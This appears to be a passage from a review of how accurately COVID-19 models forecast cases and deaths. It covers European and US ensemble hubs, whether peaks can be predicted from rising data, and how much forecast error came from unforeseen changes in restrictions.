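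The ensemble's 95% intervals contained nine of ten outcomes one week ahead in each country. Two weeks ahead, they contained seven of nine in Germany and six of nine in Poland. With so few weeks, one unusual event can change these figures a lot. For example, on 24 November Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its records. Two of the Polish teams explicitly allowed for this, and the other teams did not.

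### Europe through Delta and Omicron

A larger European hub ran from March 2021. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, scored 29 of its models in 32 countries over 52 weeks, a period that included vaccination and the arrival of two variants. The median score across the individual models, for cases and deaths together, was 1.04 relative to a baseline that assumed no change, so a typical model did slightly worse than the baseline.

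The hub's ensemble did much better, with a median relative score of 0.71, and it beat 83% of the individual scores for cases. Its advantage shrank as forecasts looked further ahead, especially for cases, where its relative score rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The 95% intervals for cases were about right one week ahead and increasingly too narrow after that.

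Sherratt and colleagues attribute the decline partly to how quickly the virus spreads. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a four-week forecast spans several rounds of infection and relies on transmission and testing staying stable throughout. If each round takes five days and a model forecasts flat cases when Rt is really 1.2, infections will be 29% above the forecast after one week and 2.8 times the forecast after four. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow infection by several weeks, so forecasters can already see many of the cases that will lead to them. The delay also varies widely, which smooths out sudden jumps in deaths.

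These scores may also slightly overstate how accurate the forecasts were for people using them at the time. The evaluation left out forecasts made around any data point that a country later revised by more than 5%, and users could not have known which points those would be.

### Combining the models

Each team submits its median forecast and the ends of its prediction intervals, and these hubs build an ensemble by taking the mean or median of the teams' values for each. The two methods can give very different results when one team's forecast is extreme. If five models forecast 9,000, 10,000, 11,000, 12,000 and 60,000 cases, the mean is 20,400 and the median is 11,000.

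The European hub combined its teams' forecasts by taking the mean until July 2021, when it switched to the median because odd forecasts were making the ensemble's range extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later recalculated both versions for the whole year. For cases one week ahead, the mean was slightly better, scoring 0.61 against 0.64 for the median (lower is better). Four weeks ahead, the mean scored 1.12, which was worse than the baseline, while the median scored 0.78.

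Giving more weight to models with a good record rarely improved case forecasts. The US hub's weighted ensemble was no better than the plain median, and Bracher and colleagues found no systematic benefit either. The weights in their study varied widely from week to week. Teams kept revising their models, and a model that does well while cases climb may do badly once they level off.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, studied how many models an ensemble needs. They used the European forecasts for five countries and scored the possible combinations of models that had forecast enough of the same weeks. Most of the improvement came between two and four models, and ensembles of four or more nearly always beat the baseline. Selecting the models that had done best over the previous four weeks gave no consistent advantage. Mixing types of model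 didn't either, but that evidence is weak because few ensembles contained only one type. They recommend collecting four to six models and taking the unweighted median, which many national health agencies could have done in 2020.

Combining models cancels errors only if the models err in different directions. In a surge, most US teams forecast too few cases at the same time, so the median of their forecasts was also too low. Only the ensemble and LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every US state, but the ensemble failed in the same weeks as the models it combined.

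### Compartmental against statistical models

A compartmental model uses information that a trend line lacks, such as the infectious period and the number of people still susceptible, so one might expect it to forecast better.

Lopez and colleagues couldn't say whether the choice of method affected accuracy, because teams described their methods too briefly and changed them along the way. The models that beat the baseline for both the states and the country included machine-learning models, a model of the growth rate, the hub's ensemble and models derived from compartmental equations.

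Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, compared model types directly while studying whether forecast errors differed between communities. They ran a regression on the county forecasts of 36 models from July 2020 to October 2022, adjusting for the horizon, the stage of the pandemic, the state and the health of the population. Relative to compartmental models, the coefficients are 7.6% higher for statistical models, 3.7% for deep learning, 12.1% for baseline models and 0.7% for ensembles.

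These percentages refer to the square root of the error. For the error itself, the gap between statistical and compartmental models is roughly 16%, and the gap for baseline models is roughly 26%. The figure for ensembles is also misleading, because the regression has a separate term for models that mix members with and without mobility data, which are the hub's own ensembles. When the ensemble term and this term are combined, the hub ensembles' errors are about 24% lower than those of compartmental models without mobility data.

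The advantage of compartmental models over statistical ones is still doubtful. Abrar and colleagues removed the largest 1% of errors before running the regression. If compartmental models produce more of these extreme errors, for example by projecting runaway exponential growth, removing them makes the models look more accurate than they were. The analysis also treats 1.5 million forecasts as independent, although they come from 36 models, so its very narrow margins of error are a poor guide to how accurate the next compartmental model would be.

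Other comparisons found no advantage for mechanistic models. *A comparison of short term probabilistic forecasts* tested statistical time-series models against mechanistic models of the same type as Flaxman's, using daily cases in six large US states during the first pandemic year. On average, the statistical models were at least as accurate, and they captured the volatility of the counts better.

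*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* has the broadest evidence, with 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths made by 47 models in the European hub between March 2021 and March 2023. Raw scores differed between types of model, but little systematic difference remained after adjusting for country, forecast horizon and the state of the epidemic. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, though the evidence for this was weak.

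Differences within each type were much larger. The best and worst entries in the German table are both compartmental models, and of the two, only DELPHI, the worst, explicitly allowed for changing restrictions. *Extended compartmental model for modeling COVID-19 epidemic in Slovenia* describes a model built for one country that had relative scores of 0.45 to 0.58 for cases in early 2022, at horizons of one to four weeks. Its developers reported that result themselves, but the scores come from the European hub.

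The SIR equations help explain why the type of model mattered so little. Over two weeks, the share of susceptible people usually changes only slightly, so an SIR model continues the current exponential trend, as a simple trend line would. The extra structure is useful when transmission is about to change, but the modeller has to specify that change, and most teams assumed transmission would stay the same.

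### Deaths, and why some models ran too high

The best comparison of models over longer horizons is for deaths rather than cases. Friedman and colleagues scored seven models on cumulative deaths up to 12 weeks ahead. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error grew from 1.0% after one week to 26.9% after 12 weeks. These percentages would be higher for new deaths than for cumulative totals. The models also predicted the date of peak deaths poorly. The typical error was 8 days for forecasts made about a week before the peak and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. On average, the models put the peak about a week too early.

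The researchers are from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and the institute's own model, one of the seven, ranked near the top. The code and data are public, so anyone can check the scores, but the researchers chose the measures.

Friedman and colleagues report that Imperial College London's model and many other transmission-based models tended to forecast far too many deaths, sometimes within the first four weeks. An earlier version of *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* gives Imperial's median error at 12 weeks as 98.8%, compared with 23.7% for IHME's. They explain that a transmission model left to run with Rt above 1 forecasts continued doubling, but real epidemics rarely keep doubling for long. As deaths rise, people avoid contact and governments impose restrictions, and growth becomes closer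 to linear.

This convincingly explains what went wrong with Imperial's forecasts, whose baseline scenario assumed that mobility and restrictions would stay as they were. It does not show that compartmental models generally forecast too high. Five of the seven models, including IHME's, had an SEIR component. The October 2020 forecasts from two of those five, DELPHI and one from the University of California, Los Angeles, were about 10% too low after six weeks because winter deaths rose more than they had forecast. Many models released that autumn made no explicit allowance for the season.

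The US case forecasts were also too low in weeks when cases were rising, which seems to contradict the claim that transmission models overshoot, probably because the forecast horizons differ. Forecasts one to four weeks ahead usually underestimated how fast cases had begun to grow. Over three months, a model that has the growth rate right and keeps it constant will end up far too high once people and governments react.

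## Can a model fitted while cases are rising say when they will peak?

*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) uses an SIR model of Spain's first wave to argue that data from the rising phase cannot settle when cases will peak under a lockdown, or whether the lockdown is strong enough to make them peak at all. An earlier version, *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusion. A forecast made in Shanghai in April 2022 seems to contradict this, because it correctly predicted the day of the peak three days in advance.

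### A lockdown that people can leave

The model adds one group to SIR, C, for susceptible people in confinement, who cannot catch the virus while they stay there. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they do essential work or because they stop following the rules:

dS/dt = −βSI/N − qS + pC

dC/dt = qS − pC

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

While few people have been infected, the flows between S and C balance, leaving a share p/(p+q) of the population outside confinement. Rt therefore falls from R0 towards R0·p/(p+q). Infections eventually shrink if that limit is below 1, but keep growing until immunity stops them if it is above 1. With an R0 of 3.4 and q at 0.2 per day, the lockdown works if p is 0.05 (Rt falls to 0.68) but fails if p is 0.1 (Rt falls only to 1.13).

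Rt takes time to get there, since people don't all enter confinement at once. After t days of lockdown it is

Rt = R0 × [p + q·e^(−(p+q)t)] / (p+q)

The growth rate of cases falls from the first day of a lockdown, whether or not the lockdown is strong enough to make cases peak. On a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, the case curve bends downwards either way. It keeps bending until cases peak if the lockdown is strong enough, but straightens into slower exponential growth if the lockdown is too weak. Officials can't tell from the bend which is happening, so Castro and colleagues argue that a slowdown is no reason to put off stricter measures.

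Some popular models predict a peak whatever the data, because they can't represent a lockdown that slows an epidemic without stopping it. A logistic curve, like the one that forecast too few cases for Italy, always levels off. Castro and colleagues point to a similar problem in a compartmental model with irreversible quarantine, which amounts to setting p to zero. Even the weakest quarantine then ends the epidemic.

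### Spain on 29 March 2020

Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spain's official count of active cases from 1 to 29 March. Spain closed its schools on 11 March, which they treat as the start of confinement, and ordered a strict lockdown on 14 March. Their Bayesian fit produced many combinations of β, γ, p and q that agreed with the data. In only 26% of them did the lockdown cross the threshold needed to stop the epidemic, and in the rest it only slowed it. The 95% range ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth.

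Active cases, which usually peak later than new cases, peaked around 18 April. That peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong, since events with a 26% chance happen about a quarter of the time. Also, on 30 March, the day after the data end, Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and Castro and colleagues think this may have played an important role. Their forecast assumed the weaker lockdown, so the peak can't confirm or refute it.

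The 26% figure is doubtful. The typical fitted values, β = 0.425 and γ = 0.021, imply an R0 of 20, far above any realistic figure for the virus in 2020. The R0 is this high because the model treats people as infectious until the authorities list them as recovered or dead, which takes 48 days on average. With an R0 of 20, the lockdown has to keep 95% of susceptible people confined, compared with 71% for an R0 of 3.4. Castro and colleagues say that values fitted this way are "effective" and needn't match direct measurements.

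The priors matter as well. They made every value of p and q between 0 and 5 per day equally likely. With an R0 of 20, this gave the lockdown less than a 3% chance of working before any data were used. The data raised that chance a lot, and a more optimistic prior would probably have led to a final figure above 26%.

### The same past with different futures

The argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage. In the first weeks of a lockdown, the number of people at risk falls mainly because people are entering confinement, and few have had time to leave it. The early slowdown therefore gives a fairly good estimate of q but a poor one of p, and the threshold depends heavily on p.

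The table compares two lockdowns calculated from the model's equations, ignoring immunity. The first uses the typical values from the Spanish fit. The second has a lower p and a very slightly lower q.

| | q = 0.062, p = 0.007 | q = 0.060, p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per day at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Growth rate per day on day 18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Active cases on day 18 (start = 1) | 76 | 76 |
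| Active cases on day 46 | 556 | 371 |
| Active cases on day 100 | 2,300 | 362 |
| Final Rt | 2.05 | 0.65 |

The second epidemic peaks on day 65, while the first keeps growing. But the two curves never differ by more than 1.5% over the first 18 days, the period Castro and colleagues had data for in Spain. Reported cases vary by much more than that from one weekday to the next.

Castro and colleagues also tested whether better data would solve the problem. They simulated an epidemic with the values in the first column, so that every count was complete and exact, and fitted the model to its growing phase. The fit still allowed a wide range of future curves. Under the fit, the lockdown had a 3% chance of working, although it fails in the simulation. They found that adding more days of data sometimes widened the range.

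This test supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim that the problem is not due to wrong or incomplete data. With perfect data, the fit correctly gave a 97% probability that the lockdown was too weak, compared with 74% for the real data. Noise therefore seems to cause part of the uncertainty about whether cases will peak, though even with exact counts the fit didn't determine how large the epidemic would get. Some of the spread comes from the fitting method, which allows for reporting errors of unknown size even when there are none. Given perfect data, a method that treated the counts as exact could in principle recover all the parameters.

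More data can help in practice. In *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, the physicist Susanna Manrubia, a co-author of the Spanish study, describes a 22-parameter model of Illinois fitted to deaths and intensive-care beds. Its range of possible futures narrowed significantly as its developers added data. But Manrubia still considers sensitivity to small changes in the parameters a limit that cannot be fixed, and says SIR predictions hold only while the rules stay the same and people follow them. She expects better models to account for how people adapt their behaviour.

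A more detailed model has the same problem, because each new group adds rates that the modeller must estimate or assume. Outside studies can supply some of these rates, but Castro and colleagues warn that many different values of the rest can often reproduce past data. Even for the plain SIR model, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, call it "problematic" to infer the parameters from noisy data well before the peak.

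Other modellers largely agreed. Samir Bhatt of Imperial College London told Physics World that the unpredictability was not new but was worth highlighting (*Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*). David Dowdy of Johns Hopkins University said that no COVID-19 model should make projections more than a few weeks ahead. Claus Wilke and Carl Bergstrom's 2020 commentary, published in the same journal as the Spanish study, has a milder title, *Predicting an epidemic trajectory is difficult*.

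### One day before England's peak

The number of COVID-19 patients in England's hospitals peaked at 17,933 on 12 April 2020. Dutta and colleagues fitted their age-structured model to hospital patients and deaths, not reported cases. They first used data up to 11 April, then refitted the model with data up to 26 April, 11 May and 23 May.

The first fit used data up to the day before the peak and forecast rapid growth regardless of the lockdown. It badly overestimated both patients and deaths. Wrong assumptions about mobility can't explain the error, because the forecast used the mobility that Google measured in the following weeks. The fit to 26 April, which had two more weeks of data, was much closer.

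The estimates show what changed:

| Data up to | Transmission probability per contact | Days infectious, cases that never need hospital | Days from becoming infectious to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 2.9 ± 1.9 | 4.1 ± 2.2 |
| 26 April | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 2.5 ± 1.1 |
| 23 May | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.8 |

The transmission probability stayed the same on average, but the infectious periods fell by about 40% in two weeks. Someone who stays infectious for less time infects fewer people, so the shorter periods help turn a forecast of growth into one of decline. In the fit, a change in one quantity can offset a change in the other, as with β and γ in the plain SIR model, and on 11 April the data had not yet narrowed down their values.

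The forecast affected the advice, because Dutta and colleagues used each fit to calculate the best mix of restrictions. The fit to data up to 11 April gave an extremely strict mix, while the fit to data up to 26 April allowed more movement to schools by the end of that month. A government that followed the model would have changed its plans within about two weeks because of new estimates, even though the virus had not changed.

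### After the peak

Forecasting gets easier once the peak has passed, but recognising the peak takes time. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-shaped growth curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had two phases. It could detect the three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. Its estimate of the size of the second phase was 223 cases one day after the last turning point, rose to 271 four days later, and settled at about 249 in June.

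Estimates of an epidemic's final size tend to settle at the same stage. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that they converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Assuming a date for the turning point, based on the season when mosquitoes become scarce, could also give a good estimate earlier. *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications* (Murph, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that information about the peak greatly stabilises a compartmental model fitted to early data. Forecasters in the spring of 2020 had no past COVID-19 season from which to get that information.

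Even after the peak, it was hard to predict when Spain's first wave would end. Castro and colleagues refitted their model to data up to 18 April and again up to 9 May. Active cases departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Their estimates from the later fit of when Spain would first have fewer than 1,000 active cases spread over about three months, centred on the end of October.

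A small uncertainty about the rate of decline is enough to produce that spread. If 100,000 active cases fall by 3.1% a day, they drop below 1,000 after about five months, compared with about eight months at 1.9% a day. The forecast also assumed that conditions would stay as they were in early May, but by the end of October Spain was in a second wave.

A plain SIR model with constant rates can produce only one peak, so it can't predict a second wave. In *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic*, a study of the Iranian city of Isfahan, the middle scenario matched daily hospital cases until mid-June 2020, but even the bad scenario did not predict the larger and longer peak that began in July.

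### Shanghai, April 2022

Shanghai locked down its Pudong area on 28 March 2022 and the rest of the city on 1 April, during an Omicron outbreak. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) forecast that daily cases would start to fall around 13 April and that the total would exceed 300,000. The team finished the forecast on 10 April, while cases were still rising, and submitted it to a preprint server on 12 April. Daily cases started to fall on 13 April, and the total passed 300,000 the next day.

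The model is not an SIR model. It has one equation, in which p is the total number of people infected so far:

dp/dt = k[p(t) − u·p(t − τ)]

Here k is the number of people one unquarantined patient infects per day, τ is the time from infection to a positive test, and u is the number of people in quarantine divided by the number who have tested positive. Quarantine includes close contacts, so u can be above 1. For the lockdown period, the fit gave k = 1.49, τ = 1 day and u = 1.04.

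The Shanghai forecast had several advantages over the Spanish one. It looked three days ahead, well within the short horizon that Castro and colleagues consider reliable. The whole city had been under lockdown for over a week, and the authorities were testing everyone once or twice a day. Infections therefore showed up in the counts within a day or two, rather than the estimated 11 or so days in Germany in 2020, so the data already contained most of the lockdown's effect. The lockdown also stayed in place through the peak. The Shanghai team deserves some credit, because the English fit shows that being close to the peak isn't enough. But one accurate forecast made three days ahead, under fixed rules, is weak evidence that forecasts made weeks earlier would be accurate.

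The same equation did less well on when the outbreak would end. The team refitted it several times to estimate when Shanghai would have fewer than 1,000 new cases a day:

| Data fitted | Forecast date below 1,000 a day |
|---|---|
| 11–21 April | about 11 May |
| 11–20 April | early June |
| 22–29 April | about 11 May |
| 22–30 April | about 14 May |
| Actual | 15 May |

Leaving out one day of data moved the first forecast by about three weeks. Jiang and colleagues present the two April versions as a strict scenario and a relaxed one with less testing and quarantine, but the parameters for both came from fits to data that differed by one day. They called the forecast of 11 May overly optimistic and preferred the later one, which turned out much less accurate.

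The equation is this sensitive because u multiplies the total number of infections. With 300,000 people infected and k at 0.66, the value from the 11–21 April fit, lowering u from 1.00 to 0.99 adds about 2,000 new cases a day. The team was trying to forecast when daily cases would reach half that number.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the model to Taiwan, where restrictions were looser. They forecast more than 4,800 deaths in the wave that began in March 2022, and by 5 August Taiwan had recorded 8,283. They limit their claims to Shanghai and other cities under China's zero-COVID policy, and call the pandemic as a whole unpredictable.

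## How much of the error came from changing rules?

The Shanghai forecasts looked three days ahead, and the rules stayed fixed during that time. A forecaster looking several weeks ahead doesn't know which rules will change and when, how strong the effect of each change will be, or how other factors such as new variants, vaccines, testing and the season will affect case counts.

Suppose a country has 1,000 new cases a day, Rt is 1.2 and the average infectious period is 7 days, so that cases multiply by e^(Rt − 1) every week. After two weeks the government closes bars and shops, and Rt drops to 0.8. If there are no reporting delays, the country is back at 1,000 new cases a day four weeks from the start. A forecaster who expected no change in the rules would have forecast about 2,200 for that day. One who expected the closure a week later than it came would have forecast about 1,500, and one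 who had the right date but thought Rt would fall only to 0.9 would have forecast about 1,200. If testing also began to find 50% more of the infections, the country would report 1,500 cases, and even a forecaster who got the date and the effect right would have forecast only 1,000.

The final case count isn't enough to tell which of these mistakes a forecaster made. To find out, researchers can compare projections that assumed the right rules with projections that assumed the wrong ones, or rerun a forecast with the rules governments imposed, but few teams have done either.

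### Seventy-two places in autumn 2020

Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison, in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*. In mid-2020 they projected infections and diagnosed cases from 15 September to 31 October 2020 for 72 cities, provinces and other areas in ten countries, to help choose sites for trials of the Janssen vaccine. They used Covasim, an agent-based model, which simulates individual people and their contacts instead of flows between groups, as a compartmental model does. Both kinds of model need the same assumptions about future rules.

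For each place they ran five scenarios. In one, the rules stayed as they were. In the other four, transmission rose by 10% or 20%, either six or ten weeks after the last day of data, to represent an easing of restrictions. Where cases were already resurging, they ran similar scenarios with tighter rules instead. The lowest and highest of the five median projections formed the range for each place.

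The number of diagnosed cases fell within the projected range in 27 places and outside it in 45. The projection was too low in 78% of the misses. Houdroge and colleagues then tested 17 possible explanations, including testing rates, poverty, age structure and temperature. Whether the assumption about future rules had been correct was the only statistically significant predictor after they adjusted for the others.

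| Assumption about future rules | Places within range | Places outside range | Share within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 26 | 49% |
| Wrong | 2 | 19 | 10% |

The odds of a hit were 25 to 26 with correct assumptions and 2 to 19 with wrong ones, an odds ratio of 9.1. After adjustment, the ratio rises to 15.04, with a 95% interval from 2.20 to 208.70. The interval is so wide because only two places with wrong assumptions were hits. Two more such hits would have cut the unadjusted ratio to 4.1. The adjusted model also fits seven variables to 27 hits, which tends to inflate odds ratios. The hit rates, 49% with correct assumptions and 10% with wrong ones, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

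The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that changes in restrictions can "largely explain" inaccurate projections. If the 21 places with wrong assumptions about the rules had fallen within range as often as the others, about 10 would have done so instead of 2. That would have reduced the misses from 45 to about 37, so wrong assumptions account for less than a fifth of the misses. Most of the misses, 26 of 45, came from places where the assumption was correct.

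Houdroge and colleagues used a loose standard for correct assumptions, though. They counted an assumption as correct if the rules changed in the assumed direction, by any amount, within a month of the assumed date, and the whole projection period was only six and a half weeks. Some of the 26 misses may therefore still be errors about rules, because a government lifted many more restrictions than the scenario assumed, or did so three weeks earlier. Houdroge and colleagues suggest that the changes may have had more or less impact than they assumed, or that behaviour or health systems changed in ways the model didn't include.

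An unexpected surge in cases may also cause both the projection error and the rule change. Suppose a city's cases rise much faster than projected because of the season or a few large gatherings, and the government tightens the rules when the scenarios had assumed an easing. This probably happened in some places, because most of the projections that missed were too low, and an unforeseen tightening alone would have made them too high.

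### Paris and New York

Another problem is that the ranges leave out the uncertainty within each scenario, and their width depends on when the data ended. New York's data ended on 7 July, so rules could change in the scenarios on 18 August or 15 September, early enough for the five curves to move far apart. The resulting range for new infections was 741 to 416,358. For diagnosed cases over 30 days, it was 0.00% to 0.64% of the population, and the actual figure was 0.18%. New York counts as a success, but the range would have included almost anything short of a very large wave.

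The data for Paris ended on 24 August, so a change of rules six weeks later would fall on 5 October, and one ten weeks later would fall on 2 November, after the projection period had ended. If the Paris scenarios used these delays, they had little time to diverge, which would explain the narrow projected range of 0.41% to 0.52% of the population diagnosed over 30 days. The real figure was 3.70%, seven times the upper end.

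More testing can't explain all of that gap. The highest scenario had 2.49% of Parisians catching the virus over 30 days, a smaller share than actually tested positive. Transmission must have been well above what the model assumed. The tighter rules France introduced that autumn would have lowered transmission, not raised it.

The dependence on dates probably also explains an odd result in the regression, where projections made from older data did better. The median gap between the last day of data and 15 September was 70 days for the hits and 43 days for the misses. Older data shouldn't make a projection more accurate, but they gave the scenarios more time to diverge, which widened the ranges.

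Two other assumptions failed more often than the one about rules. Covasim assumed a constant number of daily tests, but the real number differed by more than 25% in 58 of the 72 places. It also assumed no imported infections, but borders stayed closed as assumed in only 21 places. Neither failure was a statistically significant predictor of misses. Still, projections were within range in 8 of the 14 places with the right testing rate and in only 19 of the other 58. The adjusted odds ratio for testing was 2.63, with an interval from 0.62 to 12.22, so the data are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Some effect is likely, because reported cases rise when testing does.

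### A French forecast with and without the lockdown

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of changing rules is to run the same forecast with and without knowledge of future rules. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, did this for France in autumn 2020, though they forecast hospital admissions rather than reported cases.

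Mao and colleagues used a compartmental model with four age groups and, unusually, estimated its contact matrix with a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). They started with diaries in which 650 French people had listed everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. For each week, they gave the language model a person's age and diary, the rules in force and the state of the epidemic, and asked which of the listed contacts would still take place. They added up the answers to get that week's contact matrix. The compartmental model then projected the next week's admissions, which went into the following week's prompts.

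The four-week forecasts started from each of 13 consecutive weeks, beginning with the week of 14 September. In the real-time version, the rules in the prompt stayed as they were on the forecast date. These forecasts did well on average, with a mean weighted interval score of 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model when its contacts came from mobility data and stayed fixed after the forecast date. The largest errors came from the forecasts made on 12 and 26 October, which covered the start of the second national lockdown but had no information about it.

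Where rules stayed about the same, the projected number of contacts differed by less than 3% from the retrospective estimate over the first two weeks. Where rules tightened, the projection was 1.11 times the retrospective estimate after one week and 1.50 times after four. The language model produced both the projection and the retrospective estimate. Its prompt for the retrospective estimate contained the real rules and case counts, so the ratio measures how much the lockdown changed the model's answers. No survey measured French contacts over the same weeks to check those answers.

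Mao and colleagues then reran all 13 forecasts with the real rules for each future week, but still without data on future admissions. The average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. The forecasts now turned downwards when the lockdown came. Four weeks ahead they were 12.2% too low on average, so the model somewhat overestimated the effect of the real rules.

The difference between the two versions in the fourth week, as a share of actual admissions, is the best available estimate of how much of the error came from not knowing the rules. Stringency is an Oxford index of how strict the rules are, from 0 to 100.

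| Week of forecast (2020) | Change in stringency by week four | Fixed-rules forecast minus real-rules forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | +30.7 | +12% |
| 12 October | +33.1 | +120% |
| 19 October | +29.2 | +46% |
| 26 October | +15.6 | +131% |
| 23 November | −13.8 | −31% |
| The other eight weeks | −13.2 to +12.5 | −15% to +25% |

The average absolute difference is 31%, compared with the 21.7% average error that remained when the rules were known. The two figures can't be added to get the total error, because errors can cancel, but they suggest that the rules and everything else mattered about equally at four weeks. However, three October forecasts account for three quarters of the total difference, and the median is 12%. In most weeks, knowing the future rules would have helped less than fixing the model's other errors, but around the lockdown it mattered a great deal.

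The error from missing a rule change depends on when the change comes as well as how strict it is. The 5 October forecast missed almost as large a tightening as the 12 October forecast did, but most of that tightening came in the last week of the forecast period. Most people admitted to hospital that week had caught the virus earlier, so missing the lockdown changed the forecast by only 12%. A new rule should affect reported cases somewhat earlier than admissions, so the error from missing it would probably grow faster in a forecast of cases.

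These figures assume the forecaster knew nothing about what the government might do, but a person forecasting on 26 October, with hospitals filling up, would have given a new lockdown some probability. The gap also depends on how strongly the language model responded to rules. If it overestimated the lockdown's effect, as the 12.2% shortfall suggests, it also overestimated the error caused by not knowing about the lockdown.

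### Did the language model already have the answer?

The language models in this study came out years after 2020, and their training text almost certainly included accounts of France's second wave, which a forecaster in October 2020 did not have. Mao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out dates and calling the disease only "a febrile respiratory infectious disease" in the prompts. But the prompts still named France and gave exact counts.

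They therefore repeated the forecasts with two other prompts. One removed the country and replaced the numbers with phrases such as "a high level for the size of the population". The other named COVID-19 and gave the date. If the model were relying on its memory of the episode, it should do much worse than the original with the first prompt and much better with the second. The weighted interval scores were 1,380 with the vaguer prompt, 1,298 with the original and 1,241 with the prompt that named COVID-19. We would expect this order if recognizing the episode helped, but the scores differ from the original's by only 6% and 4%.

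The fixed-rules forecasts are further evidence that the model didn't recall when the lockdown came. If it had, forecast contacts should have dropped in November even with the rules held fixed, but they stayed far too high.

Knowledge of how people respond to a lockdown is harder to exclude. Even the vaguest prompt describes curfews, closed workplaces and 33 weeks of restrictions in response to a respiratory disease, which fits only one epidemic in living memory. The instructions also state that people grow tired of restrictions and that compliance is never perfect, which the model's developers knew in 2026 from watching the pandemic. So the test is fairly informative about how much not knowing the rules adds to the error, but the 21.7% error with known rules is probably lower than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. Mao and colleagues accept that only a new epidemic can settle the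 question.

### Kyrgyzstan after 10 May 2020

Some projections happened to assume nearly the right rules from the start. Kyrgyzstan locked down on 25 March 2020. In April, a Kyrgyz team working with an international modelling consortium gave the government five scenarios, using an age-structured compartmental model fitted by eye to cases and deaths up to 24 April. In the baseline scenario, the lockdown ended on 10 May, and afterwards only some hand washing, some mask wearing and the school summer holidays reduced transmission.

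The government did end the lockdown on 10 May. It kept schools closed to the end of the month, a partial travel ban for a few weeks, and contact tracing, which broke down in June as cases rose. Mobility was back to normal by early June. Moldokmatova, Dooronbekova and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Modelling Projections Versus the Actual Course of the COVID-19 Epidemic*, compare the baseline with what followed:

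| | Projected | Officially reported |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | End of June to first half of July | Mid-July |
| Reported cases per day at the peak | About 14,000 | About a tenth of that |
| Deaths | 6,300 by the end of the simulation | 1,362 in June and July |

They consider the timing accurate to within two weeks and the height overestimated, but they doubt the official counts. Until 17 July the health ministry counted only people with a positive laboratory test. By the end of July only 12% of cases had a positive test, and the rest had been diagnosed with pneumonia. Deaths were undercounted as well. In the first 17 days of July, 610 people died of pneumonia, about as many as in a normal year. *The mortality burden related to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021* finds that excess deaths in Central Asian countries were considerably higher than reported COVID-19 deaths in both years.

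Undercounting could therefore explain much of the tenfold gap, but probably not all of it. The model's peak has 14,000 reported and 180,000 unreported cases a day, so it already assumed that only 7% of infections would be reported. To match the official count with the same number of infections, only 0.7% of them could have been reported. The model also projected that 82.7% of the population would be infected within months. Kyrgyzstan had a second wave in October and November, which the model did not project. Moldokmatova and colleagues attribute it to mass protests after the parliamentary election, but large gatherings can't start a wave unless many people can still catch the virus, so either immunity faded quickly or the first wave infected far fewer people than projected.

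If the real epidemic infected far fewer people than the model's did, the model's good timing is less impressive. The model's epidemic peaks when susceptible people run out, and the real one would then have to have peaked for some other reason. The date of the real peak is also uncertain, since calls about symptoms to one national hotline peaked in mid-June, a month before reported cases did.

The projection was still useful for the decision it was meant to inform. It correctly predicted that ending the lockdown without other measures would overwhelm hospitals within about two months. Knowing the rules was enough to predict the direction and rough timing, but not the number of cases.

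### India from 3 May 2020

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *An India-specific Compartmental Model for Covid-19*, divided India into states and districts, linked them by estimated commuting flows and fitted the model to data up to 3 May, when the lockdown was due to end. In the first of their three scenarios, life returned to normal on that day. The second was the same but with much more testing. In the third, schools stayed closed until the end of June, contacts at work and elsewhere outside the home resumed at half their usual level, and any state where positive tests exceeded 0.01% of the population went back into lockdown.

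They then compared all three scenarios with reported cases up to 15 July. The first two projected far too many cases. The third agreed "qualitatively" with the data, and they note that it was also the closest to what India did. The agreement is weak evidence because they give no measure of the error, and the match with policy is loose because the real lockdown lasted until 31 May. But the assumption about rules made a large difference to the projections. By the end of the simulation in August, the first scenario had around 6 million deaths and the third had 1 million.

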